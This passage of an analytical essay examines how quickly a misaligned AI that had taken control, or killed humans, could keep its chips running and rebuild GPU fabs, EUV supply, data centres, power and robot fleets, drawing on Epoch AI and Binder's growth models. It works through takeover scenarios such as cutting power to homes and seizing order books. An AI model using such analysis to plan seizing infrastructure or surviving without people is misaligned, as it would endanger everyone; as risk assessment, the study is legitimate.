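The AI would also have to look for chips that give wrong answers without any warning, because they could damage its saved copies or distort its reasoning. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that heavy use can bring out defects that factory tests missed, and that Google estimated such an error happened every week or two while it was training its Gemini model. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions of this general kind to seven servers, but finding the causes took people between several hours and several days. The AI could check important work by running it on two chips and comparing the results, but that work would then need twice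 as many chips.

### The whole fleet or a few thousand chips

If an AI needed all of today's AI hardware, electricity would almost certainly fail first. Even in staffed data centres, GPUs rarely cause system-wide outages. The Delta supercomputer had eight such outages in 855 days, and Cui and colleagues found that none started with a GPU. Three came from the network, two from file systems, two from maintenance and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply. Without people, most data centres would probably lose power within days or weeks, when the grid failed and the diesel ran out, with nearly all their GPUs still in working order.

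Keeping a few thousand chips running would be much easier. At the 500 watts per chip assumed earlier for Byrnes's scenario, 3,000 chips would need 1.5 megawatts and 37,500 square metres of solar panels, about the area of five football pitches. If 9 per cent of the chips failed each year, the AI would need 270 replacements a year, which it could take from data centres that had lost power. A supply of 30,000 chips would be enough for about 24 years, even if the spares failed as fast as the chips in use.

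The AI would have to set up at least a small part of this site before the grid failed, because without power it could not direct robots to collect solar panels. It would also need robots that could replace CPUs, fans and power supplies, since at IBM's failure rates half the servers could otherwise be out of action within one to three years. With these repairs, the batteries and inverters would probably fail before the supply of chips ran out. The AI might then have 10 to 20 years to build new chips and power equipment, if its robots also lasted that long.

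## How long chips, power and data centres take to build today

A small AI site running on salvaged chips and solar panels might have 10 to 20 years to build replacements. People now build chip factories, power stations and data centres in less time than that, but with thousands of workers on each project and the whole world economy supplying them. Today's build times are still the best starting point for estimating how long the AI would take to rebuild.

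Part of each delay comes from physics or the manufacturing process, and an AI would face it too. The rest comes from permits, queues, finance and shortages of trained staff. An AI that controlled the industry could ignore permits and finance, and once one robot had learned a skill, it could copy that skill to all the others. It could also move its orders to the front of a queue, but that would not increase the factory's capacity.

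### From silicon wafer to working GPU

According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a company that buys tens of thousands of GPUs usually waits about half a year for them. Meta waited six months for 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s. Some of the GPUs may already have been in production when the buyer ordered them, so making one from scratch can take longer. The times below for each stage are rough industry figures and vary between products.

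Processing a wafer takes three to five months. A leading-edge processor has about 80 patterned layers, which take about four months at a day and a half each.

For much of that time, the wafer is waiting for a machine. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue,

*average wait = processing time × u ÷ (1 − u)*

where *u* is the share of the time that the machine is busy. If the machine is busy 90 per cent of the time, a wafer waits nine times as long as the machine takes to process it. At 50 per cent, the wait is only as long as the processing. Chipmakers keep their machines busy because they are so expensive. They can move an urgent batch to the front of every queue and roughly halve its total time, but this works only for a few batches at once. An AI that cared more about speed than output could run the whole factory half empty.

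A GPU also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of 8 to 16 memory chips joined by thousands of vertical connections. Making the memory wafers, thinning them, cutting them up and stacking the chips takes about six months. Another factory can make the processor at the same time, so the memory often determines when the GPU is ready.

Packaging and testing take about six more weeks. Machines mount the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a piece of silicon that carries the wiring between them, and one faulty stack can make the whole package unusable.

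Assembly plants then need about a month to build the GPUs into servers and racks. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and uses more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. It therefore needs liquid cooling as well as power and data cables. Shipping and installing the racks takes another month if the building is ready.

A GPU takes nine or ten months to go from blank wafer to first use. Without the waiting, it might take five or six. A change of ownership could not remove those five or six months, because the steps have to happen one after another.

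Chipmakers also can't make as much memory as their customers want. The chief executive of SK Hynix, a leading maker of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), expects the shortage to last through 2030. An AI in control could quickly get more ordinary memory by diverting it from phones and laptops. Getting more HBM would take longer, because the factories would need more equipment to drill and stack the chips.

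### Chip factories

Epoch AI's article on lead times estimates that fitting an existing chip factory with more of the latest machines takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months waiting for the machines to arrive. It estimates that a new leading-edge factory takes four to five years. Both periods start when investors credibly commit the money and end somewhere between the first chips and full production, so the figures are approximate.

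Construction accounts for much of the four to five years, and how long it takes depends heavily on the country. Factories built in the United States between 2010 and 2020 took about two and a half years to build, and TSMC's Arizona factory was expected to take about three. In Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, construction usually takes about 20 months.

The time it takes to build a chip factory depends partly on where it is. TSMC began building one in Arizona in 2021 and another in Kumamoto, Japan, a year later, and both reached volume production around the end of 2024. Builders in Kumamoto worked around the clock, while in Arizona TSMC was short of workers who could install the equipment. Location explains only part of the difference in construction time, because the Kumamoto factory also makes older, simpler chips.

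Permits can delay construction by years. Federal environmental reviews in the United States averaged four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expects them to matter less in the current political climate. An AI that controlled the government could skip these reviews.

A misaligned AI could not skip the work that follows construction. A new chip factory produces many faulty chips at first, and engineers have to find out why. They can test some steps separately, but a fault that depends on the whole process shows up only after a wafer has gone through all of it. If each run takes four months and the engineers need three attempts, one after another, the work takes a year regardless of their skill. They can reduce the number of successive attempts by testing several changes at once on different wafers.

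Without permits and staff shortages, a new leading-edge factory might take about three years. That assumes its machines arrive on time.

### The machines that print the chips

The most advanced chip factories rely on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A laser produces the light by hitting tiny drops of molten tin, 60,000 times a second in the latest machines. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so ASML and the German company Zeiss developed mirrors with more than 100 precisely made layers to direct it.

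Developing the machines took much longer than building one does now. ASML's first prototype, released in 2010, produced one watt of EUV light, which was far too little for a factory. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* dates its first shipment for high-volume manufacturing to 2018. Even if an AI obtained the finished designs, it would still need the companies that make the parts. ASML has 5,100 suppliers, and Zeiss is the only one that makes the mirrors. By the end of 2025, ASML had lent Zeiss €1.9 billion to help pay for its investments.

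ASML made 44 of its standard EUV machines in 2025. In July, ASML (2026) planned to make about 65 in 2026 and 30 per cent more in 2027, and was looking into another 30 per cent increase in 2028. That would be roughly 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). By October, ASML no longer thought this would meet demand, and some customers were asking about machines for 2030.

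Floor space does not seem to limit ASML's production. According to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the company's July call with investors, ASML can carry out its current plans in its existing buildings. To produce more than planned, it would need its suppliers to increase their output too.

Judging by past shipments, about 400 EUV machines will be in use at the end of 2026. If ASML meets its plans and then keeps making 110 a year, the number in use will double around the end of 2030. To speed this up, an AI in control would first have to expand ASML's suppliers. Going to the front of the queue would not help, because all these machines already go to chip factories.

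Chip production could double somewhat sooner, because new machines are faster than old ones. ASML's current model prints 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous model, and a version due in early 2027 will print up to 260. ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in use. Tom's Hardware notes that these add capacity much faster than new machines or factories.

The company could also make more AI chips without new EUV machines, because most of the world's leading-edge chips go into phones, computers and other products. An AI that controlled the factories could use that capacity for itself.

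### Data centres

A typical data centre takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). For the largest, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction until the site can draw a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. The one-year figure was a projection by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for its Colossus 2 site in Memphis.

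That projection was probably too optimistic. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the performance of one Nvidia H100 GPU. It recorded nothing running at Colossus 2 in early September 2025, and 280,000 H100-equivalents six weeks later. By April 2026, more than 13 months after Epoch AI first recorded the site, Colossus 2 had 560,000, about half of what Epoch AI expected it to have by July.

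The best-known quick build is xAI's first Colossus data centre, which the company finished in 122 days after being told to expect 24 months. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that xAI put it in a former Electrolux factory, so the building already existed. xAI also bought GPUs that Nvidia was already making. Colossus shows how quickly people can fit out a data centre when the building and chips are available. It is weaker evidence about how quickly an AI could build one from raw materials.

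Meta has tried to save construction time by putting GPUs in tents at its Prometheus site in Ohio. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* reports that Meta expected to complete five tents within a year, and satellite images already showed all five standing.

Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between a data centre building getting its roof and starting to operate, for fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network. Robots working around the clock might do this faster, but only once enough of them were available. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 3,000 workers in July 2025 and was due to take about two years to build.

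In November 2026, the largest AI data centre by power was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that its computing equipment draws about 1,037 megawatts, more than the 800 megawatts the city of San Diego uses on average. Colossus 2 came second, at an estimated 946 megawatts. The order could easily be wrong, because about one in five such estimates is off by a factor of more than 1.4. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity.

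The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Epoch AI projects that a Microsoft site in Wisconsin will reach about 2.26 gigawatts in 2028. Some large projects are also ahead of earlier forecasts. In its article on lead times, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to exceed 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030, but in its November 2026 ranking it expects the site to reach 1.6 gigawatts in 2028.

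Analysts disagree about how many data centre projects are late. Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, reported that the research firm Sightline Climate had counted 140 data centres due to open in 2026 and expected 30 to 50 per cent of them to open late. Together they would need 16 gigawatts of power, and Sightline found no sign of construction for up to 11 of those gigawatts. SemiAnalysis, which tracks data centres by satellite, replied that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than the five gigawatts that Sightline counted as under construction. It argued that Sightline's list included many speculative projects by inexperienced developers. But another firm, SynMax, also using satellite images, expects delays of more than three months at major projects for Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at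 40% of AI data center construction*.

A few months' difference in construction time has little effect on the date of extinction. The reported causes of delay matter more, and include local opposition, regulation, and shortages of labour, electrical equipment and power. An AI in control could remove the opposition and regulation immediately. It also would not have to raise money. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of servers and the buildings for them cost about $44 billion, including $30 billion for the computing equipment.

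### Electricity

New power supplies often take longer to build than the data centres that need them. According to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, a typical American solar, wind or battery project takes about five years, including permits, studies of its effect on the grid, and construction, and a transmission line takes about ten. Companies that order a large gas turbine now may not receive it until the early 2030s. One Ohio utility received so many requests that it stopped connecting new data centres for a time.

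Large transformers, which change the voltage between power lines and the sites they supply, often arrive two to four years after they are ordered. Buyers spend most of that time waiting for a slot at one of the few factories that can build them. Once work starts, the factory needs only months to cut and stack the steel core, wind the copper coils, dry the insulation and test the transformer.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that turbine makers can produce 50 large turbines a year and have orders for 250. An ordinary buyer placing a new order would wait five years. An AI that took over the order book could have all 50 turbines made in the first year. It would have to wait until the second year for more, and raising output above 50 a year would require new factories for turbine blades and other parts.

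Companies already avoid some of these delays by generating their own electricity. The Abilene site started on its own gas turbines and planned to connect to the grid later. According to Epoch AI, xAI may have installed turbines in Memphis before it had permits. Small turbines and gas engines can arrive on trailers and start within months, although they use more fuel per unit of electricity than a large power station. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that the developers of the largest planned sites intend to run their own power supplies without a grid connection.

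An AI that controlled the grid could multiply its electricity supply several times without building a power station, by cutting off homes and offices. American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, and 30 gigawatts is about 5 per cent of the country's generation. The AI would still need some new lines and transformers to bring the power to its data centres, or it could build new data centres where the power already was.

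This works only while somebody maintains the grid. An AI that killed everyone early would probably have to rely on solar panels, which it could install without permits or grid studies. Its power supply would then be limited by how many panels its robots could collect and connect.

### The fastest precedents

Tesla built its car factory in Shanghai in 168 days, but almost a year passed between breaking ground in January 2019 and delivering the first cars at the end of December. Tesla already made the same car in California, and at first the Shanghai factory relied heavily on parts from elsewhere. Local officials also helped with permits and finance, and an AI in control could give itself roughly the same help.

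American industry converted to war production even faster in some cases. Carmakers stopped making civilian cars in February 1942 and switched their factories to tanks, engines and aircraft parts. Shipyards cut the average time to build a Liberty cargo ship from about eight months to about six weeks. One yard assembled a ship in less than five days from large sections it had prepared in advance.

New factories for complicated products were slower. Ford began building its bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, in spring 1941, finished its first complete bomber there in autumn 1942 and was making about one an hour in 1944. Ford had the money and permits it needed, but spent much of those three years making specialised tools, training workers and fixing the production line.

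These cases suggest that determined builders can put up a factory in six months to a year and then need longer to make it work well. A chip factory is harder to build than any of these, and nobody has built a leading-edge one in anything close to 168 days.

### What sets the pace

The fastest times in this table are record times where records exist. For GPUs, chip factories and transformers, they are rough estimates of how long the work would take without queues or permits.

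| Item | Usual time | Fastest time | Step that would still limit an AI in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU, from wafer to use | 9 to 10 months | 5 to 6 months | Making and stacking the memory |
| More machines in an existing chip factory | About 2 years | About 1 year | Delivery of EUV machines |
| New leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years | About 3 years | Installing machines and reducing faults |
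| Data centre | 1 to 2 years, or up to 3.6 for a gigawatt | 122 days in an existing building | Power, cooling and fitting out |
| Large gas power station | 2 to 6 years, plus the wait for turbines | Months, with small turbines | Number of turbines that factories can make |
| Large transformer | 2 to 4 years | Several months | Number that factories can make |
| Solar, wind or battery project | About 5 years | About 1 year | Equipment and installation |

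If the chip factories are still working, how fast worn-out GPUs can be replaced depends on how long it takes to make one, which is nine or ten months. Companies had bought about 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025. At the 9 per cent annual loss rate in Meta's Llama 3 records, about 1.35 million would need replacing each year. TSMC made one to two million H100s in 2024, so even that year's output would roughly have covered the losses.

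A few EUV machines would be enough. Suppose a wafer yields 40 good processors and needs 20 EUV exposures. Then 1.35 million processors take about 34,000 wafers and 675,000 exposures. At 230 wafers an hour, one machine running all year could make two million exposures. Even at a quarter of that output, two machines could make the processors, and a few more could print the memory.

An AI couldn't keep only part of a chip factory running, even if it needed few chips. Wafers travel in batches of 25, and one batch would yield about 1,000 GPUs. The small site with 3,000 chips would lose about 270 a year, so a single batch would supply its replacements for more than three and a half years. But to make that batch, the AI would need every type of machine in the process, as well as pure silicon, chemicals, gases and spare parts. If the factories had stopped or decayed, it would first have to restore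 or rebuild them, and the time this took would then determine how soon it could get new chips. A new factory could easily be built within 10 to 20 years with today's workforce and suppliers, but perhaps not with a few robots and no suppliers.

Electricity and memory at first limit how fast the stock of chips can grow. An AI in control could get more of both by taking them from other users. After that, growth would depend on new chip factories, which take at least three years to build, and on the supply of EUV machines, which ASML plans to increase by about 30 per cent a year. Researchers disagree about whether these limits would slow an automated economy as a whole.

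## How fast an automated industry could grow from today's starting point

Binder, who calculated how fast solar power could reproduce itself, also estimated how fast a whole automated economy could grow. In the first part of his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he concludes that it could double in size about once a year with today's production methods. This agrees with the rough estimate in *The industrial explosion*, which covered only manufacturing. But he finds that the first doubling would take about four years, because today's economy makes too few machines. Both estimates start from full automation, when machines can do every production task without human labour.

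### Input-output tables

Binder's data come from input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other industry. For example, one entry gives the value of the aluminium that aircraft makers use, and another the value of the electricity used to make aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and machines that each industry owns.

The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945, he used his tables to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his prediction was off by only a couple of percentage points (Binder 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*). Military planners then used the tables to study how quickly industry could rearm for a war with the Soviet Union.

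Binder uses American tables for 2017, the latest with this much detail, and works with 398 industries. From this data he calculates the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output.

### A two-industry example

Imagine an economy with only a materials industry and a machinery industry, and with free labour. Each needs the following for every dollar of goods it makes in a year:

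| Needed per $1 of yearly output | Materials industry | Machinery industry |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used up | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Machines in place | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Machines that wear out each year | $0.20 | $0.10 |

Suppose the economy makes $100 billion of materials and $200 billion of machinery a year. The materials industry uses $20 billion of the materials and the machinery industry uses the other $80 billion. Together they have $400 billion of machines, of which $40 billion wear out each year. That leaves $160 billion of new machines for expansion, so the stock of machines grows at a rate of 160/400, or 0.4 a year. If both industries grow at this rate, they continue to use everything they make without shortages, and the economy doubles every 1.7 years.

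Now suppose the economy makes the same $100 billion of materials but only $50 billion of machines. It has $250 billion of machines and must replace $25 billion of them each year, which leaves $25 billion for expansion. Its stock of machines grows by 10 per cent a year, and $60 billion of materials is left over for consumer goods. The technology is the same, but the economy grows a quarter as fast because it makes too few machines. The von Neumann growth rate is the rate with the best mix of materials and machines, here 40 per cent a year.

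Binder solves the same problem for 398 industries:

*x = Ax + Dx + gBx*

Here *x* lists every industry's output, *A* lists the goods each industry uses up, *D* the equipment it must replace, and *B* the buildings and equipment it needs in place, and *g* is the growth rate. In this equation, all output goes into making other goods, replacing worn-out equipment or expanding. Under fairly mild conditions, only one value of *g* allows every industry to have positive output.

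These rates compound continuously, so at a rate of 0.61 a year, output grows by 84 per cent in a year. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by the rate.

### Growth with today's production methods

Binder first assumes that labour is free, then adds costs and delays one after another. This table gives the growth rate per year after each addition, with the doubling time in brackets:

| Added assumption | Factories run as much as now | Factories staffed around the clock |
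|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (0.8 years) |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) |
| Mining and drilling need twice the equipment | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1.0 years) |
| New buildings and equipment take time | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 (3.0 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) |

Robots make little difference because Binder expects them to be cheap. He assumes that a mass-produced robot costs $30,000 and works around the clock, replacing about four workers. At $30 an hour, its work is worth about $260,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Even if robots cost ten times as much and AI needed ten times as much computing power, the rate with round-the-clock staffing would still be 0.46, down from 0.79.

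This partly answers Lee's worry about repair, because a robot that wore out after a year would still have earned back its cost eight times over. But Binder assumes that the robot does as much work per hour as a person, and a robot that was useless or broken half the time would be worth much less.

Among mined resources, oil is the main limit on growth. Binder estimates that building enough factories and equipment to double the economy would use up much of the remaining oil, and that there isn't enough for an economy five times today's size. Metals are less of a problem. Copper mines would need about 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne if the economy doubled, but aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses.

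Binder's allowance for energy is probably too small if the economy has to give up fossil fuels. When he models an economy that runs entirely on electricity, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. A reader objected that four hours is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. An AI that didn't care about the climate could burn coal and gas for much longer, so it might avoid most of this slowdown.

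The delays in the table average six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Builders add materials gradually, so the average delay is about half the construction time, and a six-month delay means the building takes a year to finish. That is reasonable for an ordinary factory but not for a chip factory, which might take three years even without waiting for permits. If the average delay for all buildings were two years, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49 before counting any delay for equipment.

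The last row depends on a standard economic model of how much people choose to save. An AI that had taken over would have little reason to save at that rate, since it could limit consumption and invest nearly everything in growth. The 0.59 in the row above is therefore a better guide to what such an AI could achieve, as long as it fed the people it still needed.

Binder also tried the free-labour calculation with less detailed data from other countries. He excluded Ireland and the United Kingdom because their data looked unreliable. Rates for the remaining 16 rich countries ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, so the result is not specific to American industry.

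### Why the first doubling takes longer

Today's economy resembles the slow-growing version of the two-industry example. Machinery makes up 1.1 per cent of American output but would make up 17 per cent in the fastest-growing mix of industries. Metal production's share would have to rise from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent, and construction's from 4.7 to nearly 20 per cent.

In the example, the fastest way to fix the mix is to use every spare machine to make more machinery. If each new machine started work as soon as it was made, machinery output would rise from $50 billion to $200 billion in about two years, while materials output would not grow. Only then could both industries grow at 0.4 a year, doubling every 1.7 years. The first doubling of materials output would therefore take nearly four years.

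Binder also gives a simple formula for the first doubling. Suppose the existing economy produces *Y* a year and invests a share *i* of it in a new, fully automated industry. The automated industry has factories and machines worth *K*, and reinvests everything it makes. Its capital grows by

*dK/dt = gK + iY*

where *gK* is what it builds for itself and *iY* is what the old economy contributes. If it starts from nothing,

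*K = (iY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)*

Total output has doubled when the automated industry also produces *Y* a year. If each dollar of yearly output needs *v* dollars of capital, this happens when *K = vY*. Putting that into the equation and solving for time gives

*t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gv/i)*

The United States now invests about 13 per cent of its output in buildings, equipment and housing. With *g* = 0.6, *v* = 3 and *i* = 0.13, the formula gives a first doubling time of 4.5 years, close to Binder's figure of about five. If the old economy invested only 0.1 per cent of its output, the first doubling would still take only about 12 years. The growth rate matters more than the investment share, and halving *g* to 0.3 while keeping investment at 13 per cent lengthens the first doubling to almost seven years.

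The result is probably a little too slow, because *v* = 3 is roughly today's average, which includes houses and offices. An automated industry that grows at 0.6 a year has to produce at least 60 cents of goods a year for each dollar of its capital, so its *v* can be at most about 1.7. With that value, the first doubling takes 3.6 years.

Binder's full calculation covers 71 broad industries and keeps people's consumption at or above today's level. He measures growth by energy production, because everything needs energy and the energy industry is the slowest important one to expand. In the calculation, machinery and metal production double within months.

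| Conditions | First doubling of energy | Next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Factories run as much as now, no delays | 4.3 years | 1.9 years |
| Around the clock, no delays | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Around the clock, half-year delays, half of output invested | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| Around the clock, one-year delays, 30 per cent invested | 6.7 years | More than 3 years |

The third row is the most useful for a society that people still run. Binder summarises his results by saying that electricity would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

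An AI in control could get more electricity before the first doubling by cutting off homes and offices, but it could not turn houses into machine tools. Binder found that scrapping existing buildings and equipment and reusing their parts saved a few months at most, with consumption kept at today's level.

### Twenty million robots in four years

In Binder's round-the-clock scenario without delays, the number of robots grows from almost none to more than 20 million in about four years, and to hundreds of millions by year eight. Money would not be the main obstacle, since 20 million robots at $30,000 each would cost $600 billion, or roughly half a per cent of American output over those four years.

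He checks this against Epoch AI's 2025 study of humanoid robot supply chains. Epoch AI thought factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. It also found that output of some better-established kinds of robots had doubled every 10 to 16 months.

Factories made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If output kept doubling every six months, they would make about 64,000 in 2026 and 16 million in 2030, slightly above the top of Epoch AI's range. If it doubled once a year, they would make only about half a million in 2030. Binder's 20 million robots in four years therefore requires growth to continue at roughly its present rate for years after the industry is no longer small.

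Epoch AI estimated how many robots the world's factories could make in a year, while Binder calculated how many an economy would own if it were trying to grow as fast as possible, so the studies support each other less than they seem to. Neither figure is evidence that the robots would be good enough to replace people. Binder argues that this depends mostly on software, since people have used remotely controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. Lee and Brooks would reply that those arms did a narrow range of jobs and that skilled technicians maintained them.

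### How much faster other production methods could be

Companies designed today's methods for human workers, who are expensive and need workspace. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how fast the economy could grow if companies changed those methods without inventing anything new. His central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

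He is most confident about removing what only people need. An automated mining company doesn't need offices, a payroll department or cabs in its trucks. With realistic delays for each industry, this change raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88. He also considers running every factory almost as well as the best ones, building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and using more labour where that saves machinery. Together, the four changes raise the rate to about 1.3.

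When growth is fast, durability is worth little, so it makes sense to build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, like Binder's one-year solar panels. But nobody has measured how far engineers could simplify most equipment in this way. Binder took the limits for his more optimistic estimate from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and says no empirical numbers support them.

Older production methods could also speed up growth. When Binder applied his free-labour calculation to American tables going back to 1947, he found that the maximum growth rate had more than halved since that year. Companies had replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also meant that each tonne of steel required more equipment. If robot labour is nearly free, a 1947 steel mill with many workers and few machines may be the better choice for fast growth. Combining the best methods from five different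 years gives a maximum growth rate of 1.1 in his most cautious version and 1.7 to 1.8 in his boldest.

Delays limit how much these savings can achieve. In the simplest case, where an economy could grow at a rate *k* without delays and every new machine takes *T* years to start work,

*g = k × e^(−gT)*

With a half-year delay and *k* = 1, growth is 0.70 a year. Doubling *k* to 2 raises it only to 1.13, because a faster-growing economy loses more while machines wait to be installed.

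For an AI that needs its first replacement chips, Part 3 matters less than these figures suggest. New methods would speed up later doublings more than the first one, because the AI would have to build most of the simpler equipment before using it.

### Would advanced chips hold everything back?

One commenter on Part 1 expected a fairly fast industrial explosion but thought leading-edge chips might be the main obstacle, because doubling their production every year could be hard with current technology. He doubted that money alone could quickly expand such a complicated industry with long lead times, and thought chips might become the limit after about four doublings, if not immediately.

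Binder, who posts on the forum as djbinder, replied that chips would be only a small part of an automated economy's equipment, even if they cost much more than he assumed. He added that an economy could make up for long construction times by building more factories at once. He admitted that he hadn't investigated this in detail and that his tables might miss a shortage within a larger industry.

His second point works better for later growth than for the first few years. If a chip factory takes three years to build, starting eight today instead of one gives an economy eight new factories in three years, but none of them opens any sooner. Someone still has to make the lithography machines for all eight, and until the new factories open, the economy has only its existing ones.

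How much that would matter depends mainly on how much computing power an AI worker needs. Binder uses an estimate that a computer doing a million billion operations per second (one petaflop) could match a human brain. One of his eight-GPU servers does about 30 petaflops, enough for about 30 robots. Twenty million robots would therefore need about 5.3 million H100 GPUs, around a third of the H100-equivalents that companies had bought by late 2025. Three hundred million robots would need about 80 million. Today's EUV machines could print the processors for those 80 million GPUs in less than three months if they made nothing else, although memory and packaging would take longer.

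But the plausible range around the estimate of one petaflop per robot spans a factor of 10,000. If a robot needed 100 times as much, 20 million robots would require more than 500 million H100s, about 35 times as many as companies had bought. Each server would then replace only about 1.3 workers and take almost five years to pay for itself. Binder accepts that growth could slow a lot if computing cost 1,000 times more than he assumes, but he expects the cost to fall too quickly for the slowdown to last.

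He later added separate delays for chip factories. He allows 90 days to make a wafer today and assumes that advanced AI could cut this to about 30. For a processor with 80 layers, that leaves nine hours per layer, compared with the usual day and a half or so. Some of the usual time is spent waiting, but a threefold cut is optimistic, and it would not increase ASML's output of EUV machines.

### What averages can hide

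The same problem affects every scarce part. An input-output table treats each industry as though it made one product, so if the machinery industry doubles in the calculation, it can supply twice as much of any kind of machinery, including EUV machines. But a factory that makes excavators cannot make the Zeiss mirrors those machines need, even with more steel.

The equipment data are coarser still, covering only about 70 groups of industries, so Binder has to give most of his 398 industries the average for their group. He also treats the United States as a closed economy, although it imports most of its advanced chips from Taiwan and all its EUV machines from the Netherlands.

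Averaging can also make growth look too slow. When Binder used 45 industries instead of 398, the American rate came out at 0.54 instead of 0.61. He thinks more detailed tables would probably raise the other countries' rates as well, because an economy can expand the most efficient parts of an industry and neglect the rest. But even 398 industries are too few to show a component that only one company can make. His model is good evidence that the economy has enough steel, power and construction to grow quickly, but much weaker evidence that no single component would run out.

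### Why many economists expect slower growth

Some tasks may be hard to automate. Binder argues that people whose own jobs had been automated could do these tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, he says, production could grow twentyfold before there were too few workers, and by then AI would probably have learned to do the remaining tasks.

This is a reasonable reply about growth, if the displaced workers can learn the remaining tasks. But it does not help an AI that is trying to kill everyone, because even an economy that had grown twentyfold would stop if the people still doing one task in 20 died.

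The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti think that unautomated tasks, which they call weak links, will hold back growth for much longer. If a product takes nine hours of work that machines can do and one hour that they cannot, even infinitely fast machines raise output per worker only tenfold. Jones and Tonetti find that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers at the same kind of task, so growth accelerates, but slowly, as machines take over more tasks. In an earlier version of their paper, they estimated that this acceleration would make output only 4 per cent higher by 2040, and 19 per cent higher by 2060, than it would otherwise be.

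Jones and Tonetti base their forecast on past automation, which happened one task at a time, while Binder assumes that every task is already automated. He writes in Part 1 that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen. He says they may be right, but that this is a claim about technology. He also criticises a widely cited estimate that AI will add about 1 per cent to American output over ten years, because it assumes that AI will hardly improve on what it could do in 2023.

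Other critics doubt the theory behind forecasts of very fast growth. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, predicts that AI will greatly speed up science and technology, but forecasts growth rates orders of magnitude lower than those of the best-known optimists. Much of the essay concerns theories in which a larger economy produces more new ideas. Binder's calculation does not need new ideas, so objections to those theories do not affect it directly.

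*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the arguments and treats explosive growth as a serious possibility, but warns against overconfidence. It defines explosive growth as a year in which world output rises to more than 130 per cent of its previous peak, and points out that forecasts of it use economic models far outside the conditions they were tested in. Binder has the same problem, because he applies tables that describe an economy growing by a few per cent a year to one growing twenty or thirty times as fast.

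A reader raised a more basic objection, asking who would buy all these goods when nobody wants a new car every other day. Another replied that automated factories could keep growing without human customers, as they do in the game *Factorio*. That would be strange in a normal market economy, but an AI that had taken over could order more factories for itself.

### From full automation to self-sufficiency

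Binder's model starts from full automation, so it doesn't predict when that will happen. He says nobody knows whether AI able to do all human mental work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Energy production would double about four years after machines could replace every worker. That would be around 2040 if they could do so in 2036, roughly in line with Cotra's forecast for self-sufficient AI, or around 2080 if they could do so only in 2076, Lee's median date.

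The model bears on one part of their disagreement, the time needed to mass-produce capable robots. Lee allows 10 to 20 years for this once a prototype works. Binder's figures suggest that an economy that prioritized it could own 100 million robots in roughly six to eight years, or somewhat longer with construction delays. That would bring Lee's date forward by perhaps a decade, so most of his 50 years would remain.

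An AI also would not need to wait for the whole economy to double. To survive without people, it would need enough robots to run and repair what it already had, which Cotra has guessed means millions. In Binder's scenario, an economy has that many within four years. Until then the AI would still rely on human workers, and Binder thinks more of them might move into factories during the boom.

### A restart with few robots and no people

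Binder's claim that his growth rate also applies to an economy built from scratch depends on his equation's assumption that half the inputs always produce half the output. Under that assumption, an economy of any size can grow at the same rate, but a real chip factory can't be built at a millionth of the usual size.

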